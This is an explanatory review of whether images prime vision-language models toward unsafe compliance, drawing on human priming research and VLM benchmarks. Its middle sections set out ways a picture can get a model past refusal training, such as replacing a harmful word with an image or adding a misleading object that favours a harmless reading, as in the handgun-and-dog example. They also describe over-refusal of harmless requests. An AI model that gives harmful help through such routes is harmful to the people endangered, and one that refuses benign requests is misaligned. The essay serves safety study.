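# Image Priming and Unsafe Compliance in Vision-Language Models

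## What would it mean for an image to prime an unsafe answer?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that takes images as well as text and answers in text. A user can photograph a rash, a bill or a broken tap and ask a question about it. Developers train these models to decline requests that would help someone do serious harm, much as they train text-only chatbots. Pictures make this harder because the question typed with a photograph is often vague ("how do I open it?"), and the model has to work out from the picture what it refers to.

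In psychology, priming means that one stimulus, the prime, changes how a person processes another, the target. The image-priming hypothesis is that a picture related to some concept changes the meaning a VLM assigns to ambiguous words, and so leads it to give help it should have refused. For this to be true, the model's interpretation must change more than is justified by what the picture reveals about the user's meaning, and that change must cause the model to answer instead of refusing.

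### How a picture reaches the language model

A typical VLM has three parts. The vision encoder, a neural network trained on pictures, turns each small patch of the image into a vector, a list of numbers summarising what is there. A much smaller network, the projection layer, converts those vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes patches and words together as one sequence.

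Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, write this compactly. With E for the encoder, P for the projection layer and f for the language model, an image x becomes a list of patch vectors Z = P(E(x)), and the probability of an answer a to a question q is

p(a | x, q) = f(a | Z, emb(q))

where emb(q) stands for the word vectors of the question. The model simply gets one list after the other. In their experiment the language model had 743 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), came without any ability to see, and stayed exactly as it was. They trained only a projection layer of about 50 million parameters to connect it to an existing encoder. On MMMU-Pro, a test of college-level questions about images, the combination scored 56.8% with the pictures and 42.3% without them. A language model can evidently use patch vectors as if they were unfamiliar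 words.

Priming by image is at least mechanically possible. A language model uses the other vectors in the sequence to determine the meaning of an ambiguous word, so "bank" gets a different meaning near "river" than near "loan". *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes that in the Qwen2.5-VL family of open models, patch vectors enter the context like the vector of any other token (a word or piece of a word). A photograph of a river can therefore influence how the model interprets "bank", somewhat as the word "river" would.

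Most developers do change the language model, though. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the Qwen team started from its Qwen3 text models and first trained only the projection layer, on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material. It then trained all three parts together on roughly a trillion more. The language model inside a finished VLM may therefore behave differently from the text model it started as.

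### Where refusals come from

One of those habits is refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI traditionally trained models either to comply fully or to decline outright, depending on the user's apparent intent. Developers typically show the model examples of good answers and good refusals, then use reinforcement learning to reward it for choosing correctly between them.

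The weakness of this training is that it relies on how a request appears to the model. Yuan and colleagues gave o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic compound from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that looked like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which made the purpose slightly plainer. The difference therefore came from how the model interpreted each request. Anything else that changes that interpretation, including a picture, might also change whether the model answers.

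OpenAI's newer method, safe-completions, which it used for GPT-5, evaluates the answer instead. Each answer receives a reward r = h × s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, both between 0 and 1, so a plainly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is. This should reduce the harm from misunderstood requests, because some details are dangerous whatever the user meant. It can't eliminate the problem, because the danger of advice often depends on whom or what it is about.

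Nearly all of this training began with text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) explains that many VLMs get little more because unsafe combinations of image and text are much harder to collect than unsafe sentences, so a VLM typically inherits its safety behaviour from the language model inside it. This is most literally true of VLMs made by attaching an encoder to a finished language model, as were six of the ten in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The other four were natively multimodal, meaning that their developers presented them as built for images and text from the start. Even so, Li and colleagues found that whether a model refused depended mainly on the words of the request, and much less on the image.

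### One request, three photographs

The meaning of "What's the quickest way to put him down?" can depend on the image beside it. Oxford Learner's Dictionaries' *put down* entry includes putting a baby to bed and killing an animal because it is old or sick. The Wiktionary definitions collected by OneLook add executing a person. The question is about bedtime when it accompanies a photograph of a cot, and about euthanasia when the photograph shows a sick dog at the vet. It sounds like a question about murder when the photograph shows a handgun.

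Here the text request is the target and the photograph is the prime. The *reading* is the meaning the model assigns to the request, and the *joint meaning* is what the text and image mean when properly understood together. Psychologists use very similar examples with people. In one example from *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on unconscious cognition, a reader who sees the word "river" before "They stood by the bank" takes the bank to be a riverside.

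None of the three photographs necessarily misleads the model. Someone who attaches a picture of a sick dog has shown the model who "him" is, and the model would be wrong to ignore the dog. A change in how the model reads the request is *use of evidence* if the image justifies it in this way, and priming otherwise.

If the user has photographed a handgun and is asking about it, the gun is evidence, and the model should take the question as a threat. If the same gun is on a shelf in the background of a picture of a toddler standing in a cot, the parent is asking about the toddler. If the model then interprets the question as being about killing because a gun is in the frame, the gun has acted as a prime.

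A gun in the background might be real evidence of what the user means. Suppose the words alone make the bedtime interpretation nine times as likely as the killing interpretation. Suppose also that people who mean to kill someone are three times as likely as parents to send a picture with a gun in the background. The odds in favor of bedtime should then fall from 9:1 to 3:1. If the model instead behaves as though the odds were even, it has overshot by a further factor of three, and that extra factor is the priming.

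Nobody knows the correct factor for real photographs, so priming is hard to measure in the cases people care about. One way round this is to choose a task to which the image is irrelevant, so that any effect of its content is an overshoot. In *The Effects of Visual Priming on Cooperative Behavior in Vision-Language Models*, Ong (2026) showed models pictures of kind or aggressive behaviour while they played an unrelated game. When a request about a photograph is ambiguous, the image's justified influence is rarely so easy to separate from the overshoot. Experiments on people have the same problem. In *Strategic and Non-Strategic Semantic Expectations Hierarchically Modulate Neural Processing*, related words sped up responses by 15 milliseconds when primes rarely predicted the target and by 36 when they usually did.

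### Two routes to a harmful answer

*Unsafe compliance* means giving help that is harmful once image and text are understood together. Priming could produce it in two quite different ways, by pushing the model towards a harmful reading or towards a harmless one.

In the harmful reading, the parent sends the picture of the toddler, the gun on the shelf leads the model to interpret the question as being about killing, and the model answers that question. This can happen only if the model misreads the request and then fails to refuse what it now takes to be a request for help with a murder, which is the kind of request that refusal training covers best.

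Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model refuses 95% of the time when it reads the request as being about killing and 2% of the time when it reads it as being about bedtime. If the gun raises the chance of the killing reading from 10% to 50%, refusals go up by 0.40 × 0.93, or about 37 percentage points, while harmful answers go up by 0.40 × 0.05, or 2 points. The person most often affected is a tired parent whose question is refused. This is *over-refusal*, declining a request that is harmless once image and text are understood together, and it is a familiar failure even without images. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025), which tests models for exaggerated refusals, has a category for words with both a safe and an unsafe meaning.

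Priming the harmless reading has the opposite effect. For example, someone pointing a handgun at a man asleep in an armchair might take a photograph that also shows an old dog on the rug beside him. The joint meaning is a threat to the man, but the dog makes the veterinary reading possible, and a model that adopts it may explain how to end a life quickly. This can happen even if the refusal training works, because the model has interpreted the request as harmless. With the same invented rates, if the dog lowers the chance of the killing reading from 90% to 50%, the refusal rate falls by about 37 percentage points, and each lost refusal becomes an answer.

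The harmless reading leads to unsafe compliance only when the answer to it also serves the harmful purpose, as information about lethal drugs might. If the misleading object had been a cot, the gunman would have received tips on bedtime routines, which would not have helped with a murder. This limits which requests are at risk, but for those requests this looks like the more worrying route in a model that is good at refusing harmful requests.

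A real priming effect could raise or lower refusals, depending on which reading of the request the picture favours and how reliably the model refuses under the harmful reading. Showing that a picture changed the reading therefore does not show that it made the model less safe. Experimenters have to measure whether refusals rose or fell, and count refusals of harmless requests as well as answers to harmful ones.

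### Other causes that look like priming

The arithmetic above also assumed that the picture changes only the reading, but real pictures may do more. *SAVeS* (2026) reports that visual markers and text prompts can alter a VLM's safety decisions while the hazard in the scene stays the same. This could be priming, but an image could also change a model's answer for at least four other reasons.

The presence of any image may matter, whatever it shows. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a blank white canvas, which depicts no concept and so can't prime one. Attaching it to harmless questions on sensitive subjects raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate from 12% to 63%. Attaching it to a separate set of harmful requests raised Pixtral-12B's rate of harmful answers from 48% to 81%.

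An image may lead to an unsafe answer because it replaces harmful words in the text. A user who replaces the word "gun" with a photograph of a gun removes the word that the model learned to react to, without necessarily changing how the model interprets the request. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot test in which 98.3% of responses were safe when the harmful cue was in the text and 53.3% were safe when it was in the image.

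The image may change the *refusal threshold*, which is how harmful a request must seem before the model declines it. The model would still interpret "put him down" the same way but become stricter or more lenient. Zhang and colleagues interpret their blank-canvas result this way. Their reason is that refusals of neutral instructions rose by at most 2 points on three of the four commercial models they tested, while refusals of sensitive but harmless questions rose by 23 to 51 points on three of the four.

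Finally, the model may fail to combine image and text. It might answer the sentence as if the gun were not there, or recognise the gun without connecting it to the sentence. Xiao and colleagues examined 200 unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B to requests whose wording was harmless. In 37% of them, the model showed no sign of having noticed the danger in the picture, and in the other 63% it addressed the risky element but missed its implications for safety.

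Several of these causes can operate at once. In Ong's version of the prisoner's dilemma, Pixtral-12B made the selfish choice in 74 of 200 rounds with no picture, about 126 with pictures of kindness and about 147 with pictures of aggression. Comparing the aggressive pictures only with no picture would attribute all of the about 73 extra selfish choices to the pictures' aggressive content, but there were only about 20 more selfish choices with aggressive pictures than with kind ones.

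## What did priming experiments on people find?

Psychologists have run priming experiments since the early 1970s, and how well the results hold up depends on what the prime is supposed to change. People reliably recognise a word a fraction of a second faster after seeing a related one. The evidence that primes change how people interpret an ambiguous description is much weaker, and psychologists still argue about whether primes change what people do.

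The image-priming hypothesis requires something like all of these effects to occur in sequence in a VLM. A picture of a gun would first have to make the concept of killing more available, then change how the model interprets "put him down", and then change its answer.

### Recognising words

Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, showed 12 high-school students two strings of letters, one above the other, and asked them to press "yes" if both were real words. The students took 855 milliseconds on average when the words were associated, like "bread" and "butter", and 940 when they weren't, like "bread" and "doctor". Eleven of the 12 were more than 30 milliseconds faster on the associated pairs. Another 12 students judged whether the two strings were the same kind, both words or both nonsense, and they were 117 milliseconds faster on the associated pairs.

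These results are convincing partly because Meyer and Schvaneveldt made the unassociated pairs by swapping partners between associated pairs, so that "bread–butter" and "nurse–doctor" became "bread–doctor" and "nurse–butter". Both conditions therefore used the same words, so a difference in how easy the words were can't explain the results, which leaves the pairing as the explanation.

The usual theory of why this happens is spreading activation, which treats memory as a network of links between related concepts. Reading "bread" activates the concept of bread, and some of that activation spreads to "butter", so the reader needs less evidence from the page to recognise "butter". Meyer and Schvaneveldt similarly proposed that associated words are closer together in memory, but they cautioned that the students might have recognised the words without retrieving their meanings.

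The students could also have been guessing, since someone who has just seen several matching pairs may start to expect each word's partner. James Neely tested guessing separately from spreading activation in *Semantic Priming and Retrieval from Lexical Memory* (1977). He told participants that after the word "body" they should expect part of a building, such as "door". When the target came a quarter of a second after the prime, "body" still sped up recognition of "heart", which they were not expecting, but not of "door". With a longer gap, participants recognised "door" faster, and "heart" more slowly, than they did after a row of Xs.

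The row of Xs was a neutral prime, which gave Neely a baseline for measuring separately how much a prime sped up or slowed down responses. Meyer and Schvaneveldt had no such baseline, so their 85-millisecond difference might have come from "bread" helping with "butter" or from "bread" interfering with "doctor".

Neely's result also fits the distinction between priming and use of evidence. If "body" usually comes before a word for part of a building, a participant who sees "body" and expects "door" is using evidence. The faster recognition of "heart" is priming, because participants had reason to expect a building word instead.

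For a picture to prime a word, activation has to cross from one kind of stimulus to another. Swinney, Onifer and colleagues found in *Semantic facilitation across sensory modalities in the processing of individual words* (1979) that hearing a word made people faster at recognising a related word on a screen. Sperber and colleagues reported in *Semantic Priming Effects on Picture and Word Processing* (1979) that people also named a written word faster after seeing a related picture.

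Anderson, Benjamin and Bartholow (1998), in *Does the Gun Pull the Trigger?*, showed people a picture and then timed them as they read a word aloud. People read aggressive words faster after a picture of a weapon than after a picture of something else. Seeing a weapon seems to make violent concepts more available. But the target words were unambiguous, like "assault", so the experiment didn't test whether seeing a gun changes how people interpret an ambiguous phrase like "put him down".

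### Choosing between two meanings

When a word has two meanings and the rest of the sentence fits only one, that context might keep the listener from activating the wrong meaning, or the listener might activate both and then discard the wrong one.

David Swinney tested how listeners process ambiguous words in 1979, using sentences such as one about a man who finds "spiders, roaches, and other bugs" in his room. Just as the word "bugs" ended, listeners were faster to recognise both "ant" and "spy" on a screen, although the sentence was plainly about insects. A few syllables later, they were faster only for "ant".

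Other psychologists doubted that each listener had activated both meanings. *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension* (Onifer and Swinney, 1981) describes the rival theory that people try the most common meaning first and stop if it fits. The earlier experiments had mostly used words whose two meanings were about equally common, so some listeners might have started with one meaning and some with the other. The average would then look as if everyone had activated both.

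Onifer and Swinney therefore chose 16 words that each had a common and a rare meaning. When they asked people for the first meaning that came to mind, an average of 89% gave the common one. Under the rival theory, a sentence that fits the common meaning should leave the rare meaning inactive. They played such sentences to 40 students. As each ambiguous word ended, the students saw a string of letters on a screen and had to decide whether it was a word. They recognised words related to the common meaning 47 milliseconds faster than unrelated words, and words related to the rare meaning 99 milliseconds faster. The students were unlikely to be guessing, because a related word that fitted the sentence appeared in only 4 of the 56 trials.

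Their second experiment, with 64 students and 48 new ambiguous words, added a delay. The table gives the advantage over unrelated words in milliseconds.

| Meaning that fits the sentence | Meaning related to the word on screen | Immediately | 1.5 seconds later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | 34 | 29 |
| Common | Rare | 34 | −3 |
| Rare | Common | 25 | −1 |
| Rare | Rare | 72 | 52 |

All four kinds of related word had an advantage at first, but after 1.5 seconds only the words that fitted the sentence still had it. People may select the fitting meaning much sooner, since Onifer and Swinney cite an experiment by Simpson in which the rare meaning had lost its advantage after 150 milliseconds.

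Onifer and Swinney concluded that people automatically retrieve every meaning of a word before they consult the context. That order now looks doubtful. *Words in context*, which examines the brain's electrical responses to words, reports that the effects of individual words and of the wider context follow a similar time course. Context could also weaken the effects of individual words, which shouldn't happen if people consult it only afterwards. The dispute is about the first fraction of a second, though, and on either account context helps to settle the meaning quickly.

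People can have a meaning active in their minds without settling on it, and the same may be true of models. If a picture of a gun made the concept of killing more active inside a VLM, the effect would resemble the brief advantage for "spy", and the model might still interpret the question as being about bedtime.

The sentences in these experiments were also good evidence of what the ambiguous word meant, since a mention of spiders and roaches indicates which kind of bug the man has found. A stricter test of the image-priming hypothesis would use a prime that has no bearing on the later sentence, and some evidence of this kind exists. People who meet an ambiguous word in a sentence that supports its rarer meaning are more likely to retrieve that meaning about 20 minutes later, even if they heard the word the first time and read it the second. The first sentence gave them no information about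 the later use of the word, so this is priming of an interpretation. These conditions are still more favourable to priming than a picture would be, because the prime contained the ambiguous word itself, while a photograph of a river doesn't contain the word "bank".

### Judging an ambiguous person

Social psychologists have tried to prime how people interpret whole descriptions. In *Category Accessibility and Impression Formation*, Higgins, Rholes and Jones (1977) gave 60 Princeton students two studies that appeared unrelated. In the first, students named the background colours of slides while holding a word in memory, and four of the ten words were personality traits. In the second, they read about a man called Donald who has climbed Mt. McKinley, thinks he might sail across the Atlantic, feels no need to rely on anyone and rarely changes his mind.

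Higgins and colleagues had checked beforehand that each part of the description was ambiguous. When they showed the passage about Donald's adventures to 30 other people, 43% chose a word like "adventurous" and 43% a word like "reckless".

The trait words seemed to influence how students described Donald. Of the ten students who had held "adventurous", "self-confident", "independent" and "persistent" in memory, seven described him in mostly favourable terms and one in mostly unfavourable terms. Of the ten who had held "reckless", "conceited", "aloof" and "stubborn", one was mostly favourable and seven were mostly unfavourable. Most students did more than repeat the words they had heard. About 55% of the trait words they used were new ones with similar meanings, such as "daring", and the result was much the same when Higgins and colleagues left out the repeated words.

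A simpler explanation is that pleasant words put people in a generous mood. To test this, Higgins and colleagues gave two more groups of ten students traits that were just as likeable or unlikeable but didn't apply to Donald, such as "neat" and "grateful" or "clumsy" and "sly". After the pleasant words, two students were mostly favourable and five mostly unfavourable. After the unpleasant words, five were favourable and three unfavourable, a slight difference in the opposite direction to what mood would predict. A prime seemed to matter only when it was *applicable*, meaning that the description could reasonably be read the way the prime suggested.

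Applicability, or whether a primed idea fits what is being interpreted, is probably the most useful concept in this literature for thinking about images. A gun could prime a violent reading of "put him down" because the phrase can mean killing. "How do I warm his milk?" has no violent meaning. If a picture of a gun made a model equally likely to refuse both requests, the picture more likely made the model cautious about everything than primed a violent reading.

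The experiment is weak evidence, however. Each group had only ten students, and the results were less clear when Higgins and colleagues asked a wider set of students how desirable Donald was as a person. On a scale from −5 to +5, those who had heard applicable favourable traits rated him only 0.5 points higher than those who had heard applicable unfavourable ones, a difference that could easily be chance. Ten to 14 days later, the gap was 1.8 points. Higgins and colleagues suggested that the students had at first corrected for a biased impression and later stopped. That is possible, but they reached this explanation after seeing the data.

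### The hostile Donald

Two years later, Thomas Srull and Robert Wyer used a similar design to study hostility, in what became one of the best-known experiments in social psychology. As McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018) describe in *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, participants made short sentences out of scrambled words, such as "break his nose" or "break his hand" from "hand break his nose". For some people 80% of the sentences were hostile, and for others 20%. Everyone then read about another Donald, who, for example, insisted that a waitress replace all the silverware because it was dirty. In the conditions most like those of the replication, people who had made mostly hostile sentences rated Donald about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10 than the other group did.

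Three points is a remarkably large effect for a word puzzle, and there were reasons to doubt it. Srull and Wyer had divided 96 participants among 24 combinations of conditions, with only four people in each. Wyer later acknowledged that the published statistics might contain an error. Srull and Wyer's follow-up, *Category accessibility and social perception*, used 256 students in three experiments. McCarthy and colleagues point out that a similar study the pair published in 1980 had standard deviations about six times as large and a much smaller effect.

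The 2018 replication involved 26 laboratories and 7,373 participants. The researchers fixed their methods in advance, and Wyer reviewed the plan. The researchers wrote new scrambled sentences because the originals were no longer available, and they renamed Donald "Ronald" so that nobody would think of Donald Trump. In the main analysis of 5,610 people, the hostile sentences raised ratings of Ronald's hostility by 0.08 points and lowered ratings of a separate list of ambiguous behaviours by the same amount. McCarthy and colleagues concluded that the method doesn't produce an effect large enough for researchers to detect routinely.

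One objection to the replication was that its participants sat in lecture halls with at least 50 people, while most of the original participants had worked in quiet groups of four to eight. In 2021, a follow-up by McCarthy, Gervais and colleagues, *A Multi-Site Collaborative Study of the Hostile Priming Effect*, moved the experiment back into laboratories. It also removed every hostile sentence from the control condition, which should have made a real effect easier to see. Each of the 29 laboratories ran one version with the standard materials and another with sentences and a story it had written and tested on local participants, in case the standard materials no longer suited modern students.

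Psychologists often report such results as d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. The effect was d = 0.09 with the standard materials and 0.05 with the local ones, and neither was clearly different from zero. McCarthy and colleagues advised other researchers not to spend more resources on looking for the effect with these methods.

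Primes may still change how people interpret an ambiguous description. Higgins and colleagues used a different task, and they chose descriptions that people split on almost evenly, where a small effect should be easiest to see. But the hostility experiment closely resembles theirs, and it failed even under conditions designed to favor an effect. The safest conclusion is that a few related words have at most a small effect on how people judge a stranger.

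### Changing what people do

*Automaticity of Social Behavior* (Bargh, Chen and Burrows, 1996) made the bolder claim that primes can change behaviour directly. In its most famous experiment, 30 students unscrambled sentences. For half of the students, the sentences included words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo". The researchers then secretly timed the students walking down a corridor. Those who had read the old-age words took about 8.3 seconds, and the others took about 7.3.

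Doyen and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated the experiment with 120 people, timed them with infrared sensors, and found no difference in walking speed. In a second experiment, they varied what they told the experimenters to expect. Participants who had read the old-age words walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected them to. The experimenters had apparently influenced the participants unintentionally.

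Other studies of behavioural priming have had more positive results. *Priming Behavior* (Dai et al., 2023) combined 351 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.37, with little sign that selective publication had inflated it. If that figure is right, primes modestly influence what people do.

There is good reason to be cautious about Dai and colleagues' average. An earlier meta-analysis, by DeCoster and Claypool, found almost the same average effect (d = 0.35) for primes on people's impressions of others, but the large preregistered tests of hostile priming then came out close to zero. Dai and colleagues' average covers many different primes and behaviours, and some of those effects may well be real. However, it can't establish that the effect in any particular experiment is real, and a published average can be sizeable even when well-known results behind it don't replicate.

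### Why word priming holds up better

Word priming involves fewer steps than behavioral priming. The prime comes moments before the target, and the response depends directly on processing the target. For the word "Florida" to slow someone's walk, it has to activate the idea of old age, which has to activate the idea of slowness, which then has to affect how the person walks while they are thinking about something else. If only part of the effect survives each step, very little may be left at the end.

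Word experiments also collect much better data. Each of Meyer and Schvaneveldt's students responded to 24 associated and 24 unassociated pairs, so the researchers could compare the same student's responses to both kinds of pair. This kept differences between naturally quick and naturally slow people from affecting the comparison. The corridor experiment compared two different groups of people, and walking speed varies a great deal from person to person.

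With 15 people in each group, researchers have a good chance of detecting an effect only if d is at least about 1, which is very large for psychology. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.09, they would need about 1,900 people in each group. A positive result from a small experiment is therefore usually an overestimate or a false positive. If journals also prefer positive results, many of the effects they publish will be overestimates.

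In the image-priming hypothesis, the picture and the request arrive together, as in word priming, and the request is ambiguous, as the description of Donald was. But the hypothesis concerns behaviour, specifically whether the model helps, and the evidence from people is most disputed for priming's effects on behaviour.

### What carries over to models

Researchers can adapt the design of these experiments to VLMs, but the results don't show that a VLM will behave as people do. A model has no spreading activation of the kind psychologists proposed, unless its training happened to produce an equivalent.

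Researchers can't use reaction time to measure priming in a VLM, because the time a model takes to answer depends mainly on its size, the hardware and the length of the text, and doesn't show how available a concept was. They can instead measure how probable the model makes each answer, or run the same request many times and count how often the model adopts each reading.

A person who saw a gun two seconds ago has only a memory of it, but the vectors that represent a picture stay unchanged in a model's input for as long as the picture remains in the conversation. Meyer and Schvaneveldt never showed a student the same word twice, because the first encounter would have affected the second. Researchers can avoid this problem with a model by starting a new conversation for each test, so they can give it the same request with a picture of a gun, with a picture of a cot and with no picture.

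The control conditions carry over more directly. Comparing a picture of a gun with an unrelated prime, such as a photograph of a kettle, can show whether the gun changes the reading of "put him down" more than an unrelated picture does. A neutral prime can show whether a related picture pushes the model towards one reading or an unrelated picture pushes it away. But researchers would have to check that the neutral prime was neutral, since even a blank canvas can change how often some models refuse.

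A test of applicability requires a picture that is as alarming as the gun but suggests neither meaning of the request, such as a burning car. It serves the same purpose as the words "clumsy" and "sly" in the experiment on Donald. If the burning car changes the answers as much as the gun does, the cause is probably general alarm.

Delay is the hardest control to reproduce in a VLM. Researchers can put several paragraphs between the picture and the request, but that tests the effect of distance within the input rather than the passage of time that Neely studied. There is no obvious equivalent of testing people in the first quarter of a second, before expectations take hold. Onifer and Swinney dealt with expectations by making sure that the words on the screen were rarely related to the sentence. That is difficult with a VLM because the pictures in its training data nearly always belong with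 the accompanying text, so it may treat a gun in the background as relevant to the request.

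## Do images shift what models understand and choose in ordinary tasks?

Pictures change how VLMs interpret text and what they choose, even when no safety rule is involved. Much of this happens because the model uses the picture as evidence of what an ambiguous sentence means. Some effects look more like priming, but these are usually modest and hard to separate from the effect of attaching any picture at all.

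### Priming one word with another

The simplest place to look for priming is in models that only read text. Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, adapted the classic word-recognition experiment for GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. They took 300 words from the Semantic Priming Project, a database of word pairs that psychologists had tested on people, and asked GPT-3 whether each string of letters could form a word. Instead of reaction time, they measured

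confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

where P is the probability the model gives to each answer. To keep the task from being too easy, they put 5, 10 or 15 spaces between the letters of each word.

The results depended on how the prime appeared in the prompt. When the prompt stated that the prime was a word, GPT-3's confidence about four-letter targets averaged 0.76 after a related prime and 0.56 after an unrelated one. When the prime appeared as the answer to an earlier question, the averages were closer, at 0.85 and 0.78. When the prime stood alone before the question, confidence about four-letter targets was slightly lower after a related prime (0.74) than after an unrelated one (0.79). Meyer and Schvaneveldt's students were faster at "bread" and "butter" without any such introduction.

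GPT-3's largest gap may have arisen because unrelated words lowered its confidence, not because related words raised it. In that format, its confidence after related primes was about the same as in the other two formats, but its confidence after unrelated primes was much lower. A neutral prime would have settled this, but the study didn't include one. Shaki and colleagues also counted six slightly different layouts of each question as separate observations, which makes their results look more certain than they are. A gap of 0.20 probably holds up despite this, but the small reversal may not.

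A later experiment had less clear results. In *Semantic Priming in GPT*, Colombi and Strapparava gave GPT-4o mini a prime followed by a sentence with a missing word, such as "The Ferrari finished six places … the Mercedes". In this example, the target was "above", the related prime was "below" and the unrelated prime was "postage". Across 250 such sentences, they measured the probability the model assigned to the target after each prime.

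They could see only the model's most likely answers, and the target was missing from that list in about 40% of the 500 trials. Among the 127 sentences with both measurements, targets were more probable after related primes. When they estimated the missing values statistically, the difference was no longer clear (p = 0.088). Neither analysis is quite right, because a target is most likely to be missing when the model gives it a low probability. For example, if a target appeared on the list after a related prime but not after an unrelated one, that would be the expected effect of priming, but the first analysis would exclude the sentence.

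Related words can therefore change a language model's probabilities, but the effect is fragile. It can depend on whether the prompt gives the model a reason to treat the prime as relevant, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to priming rather than to the model using the prime as evidence.

### Borrowing a sentence's structure

Primes can also affect grammar. Someone who has just read "A ball is carried by a boy" is more likely to describe the next scene in the passive voice. Psychologists call this structural priming. In *Towards Human Cognition*, Xiao, Bennie and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called PRISMATIC to test for the same effect in VLMs. It has 4,208 sentences in 16 grammatical structures, paired with 1,710 photographs.

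They gave each model a prime sentence and asked it to describe a different, randomly chosen photograph. They then compared the structure of the description with two wordings of the prime, such as "A man tells stories to people" and "A man tells people stories", only one of which the model had seen. The score rose towards 1 if the description was closer to the wording the model had seen and fell towards −1 if it was closer to the other. All four models borrowed the structure of the prime to some extent.

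Two of the four were small models that Xiao and colleagues trained themselves, and these also received the photograph that went with the prime sentence. One combined pictures and words early in its processing, while the other encoded them separately. Structural priming correlated strongly with the similarity of the two photographs in the first model (0.70) but hardly at all in the second (0.07).

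Similar photographs tend to call for similar sentences, which could explain the result even if the first photograph didn't help prime the grammar. A model is likely to describe two pictures of people handing things to each other with the same construction, whatever it has just read. In the first model, priming was also stronger when the sentences had similar meanings (0.57), which fits this explanation. Each prime sentence came with its own photograph, so the experiment can't show what the photograph did by itself. A better test would keep the prime sentence the same and change the photograph shown with it.

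A less prominent result may be closer to the kind of error that matters here. When LLaVA-1.5, an open VLM, received a prime sentence, an automatic score for how well its descriptions matched the new photograph fell from 32.8 to 29.7. The prime was about a different photograph, so if it made the descriptions less accurate, it had too much influence. The score didn't fall for BLIP-2, another open VLM, and the researchers could not establish that the primes caused the mistakes they noticed.

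### Pictures that settle an ambiguous sentence

*Can visual language models resolve textual ambiguity with visual cues?* (Chung, Lim and colleagues, 2024) uses 1,000 English puns to test whether a picture can change which meaning a model gives to ambiguous words. Its benchmark, UNPIE, includes two photographs for each pun, one for each meaning. For example, a joke about a baseball player who is always trying to steal could refer to theft or to stealing bases.

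The model had to translate the pun into German, French or Korean to fit the photograph. An answer counted as correct if it was closer to a human translation of the pictured meaning than to a human translation of the other meaning. LLaVA-1.5 was correct 68% of the time in German, 66% in French and 58% in Korean. GPT-4 did a little better (71%, 73% and 66%), even though it received only captions that another model had written instead of the photographs.

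A model that ignored the photographs would translate each pun the same way twice and score 50%. LLaVA's 68% in German therefore means the photographs moved its translation in the right direction for at least 36% of the puns, and for many of the rest they made no useful difference. Some of the shortfall may come from the scoring, since a program judged which translation was closer. Chung and colleagues give no human score for the translation task, but in a different test, people who saw a benchmark picture showing both meanings of a pun picked out the matching pun 92% of the time.

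Those combined pictures also helped the models. When GPT-4 had to reconstruct an English pun from a German translation that had lost the double meaning, it succeeded 44% of the time without the picture and 58% with it.

*MUCAR* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of ambiguity. It has 1,278 questions in Chinese, English and Malay, arranged in 501 groups. Most groups repeat the same sentence and question with different pictures. For example, "The chicken is ready to eat" appears once with a live chicken and once with a cooked one, and the model has to say what the sentence means each time.

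The best of the 19 models, an 8-billion-parameter version of InternVL2.5, answered 63% of the questions correctly and got every question right in 37% of the groups. GPT-4o answered 60% of the questions correctly and got every question right in 35% of the groups. When the researchers added confusing answer options, GPT-4o's scores fell to 45% and 24%. Wang and colleagues report that the models did much worse than people.

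The group scores are more informative than the question scores because a model can get half of the questions right by always choosing the same meaning. DeepSeek-VL-Tiny seems to have almost done this. It answered 50% of the questions correctly but only 7% of the groups, so changing the picture seldom changed its answer to the right one.

MUCAR also has 372 questions in which both the sentence and the picture are ambiguous until the model combines them. "I saw an elderly friend by the river" could mean that either the friend or the speaker was by the river, and the picture doesn't show which person is the friend. GPT-4o got 53% of these questions right but only 22% of the groups. A VLM must combine text and image in this way to work out their joint meaning, and the models of that period were poor at it.

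Both benchmarks test whether models use a picture to settle what a sentence means. They show that pictures can change a model's interpretation, but that many models from 2023 to 2025 made too little use of them. This doesn't rule out priming, because a model that neglects relevant pictures can still be influenced by irrelevant ones.

### Pictures that shouldn't matter

In *Visual Priming Effect on Large-scale Vision Language Models*, Yoshida, Sakajo and colleagues (2025) gave four VLMs two tasks that don't require a picture. The first task was to answer 13,307 factual questions, such as which position the ice hockey player Roman Turek played. Each question came with one of four pictures: a guiding picture from the Wikipedia article on the question's subject, a misleading picture chosen to suggest a wrong answer, an unrelated picture taken from another question, or random coloured dots. The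 table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No picture | Random dots | Unrelated | Misleading | Guiding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 49.1 | 50.0 | 44.9 | 43.3 | 57.7 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | 50.5 | 50.6 | 47.4 | 46.7 | 56.9 |
| Llama-3.2 | 65.2 | 63.2 | 59.7 | 57.9 | 72.6 |
| Phi-3.5 | 53.0 | 52.0 | 49.4 | 46.1 | 61.8 |

The guiding pictures raised every model's score by 6 to 9 points, but this is weak evidence of priming because a picture can reveal the answer, as a photograph of Turek in a goaltender's pads does. All four models did worse with the misleading pictures, which is stronger evidence because those pictures gave them no good reason to change their answers.

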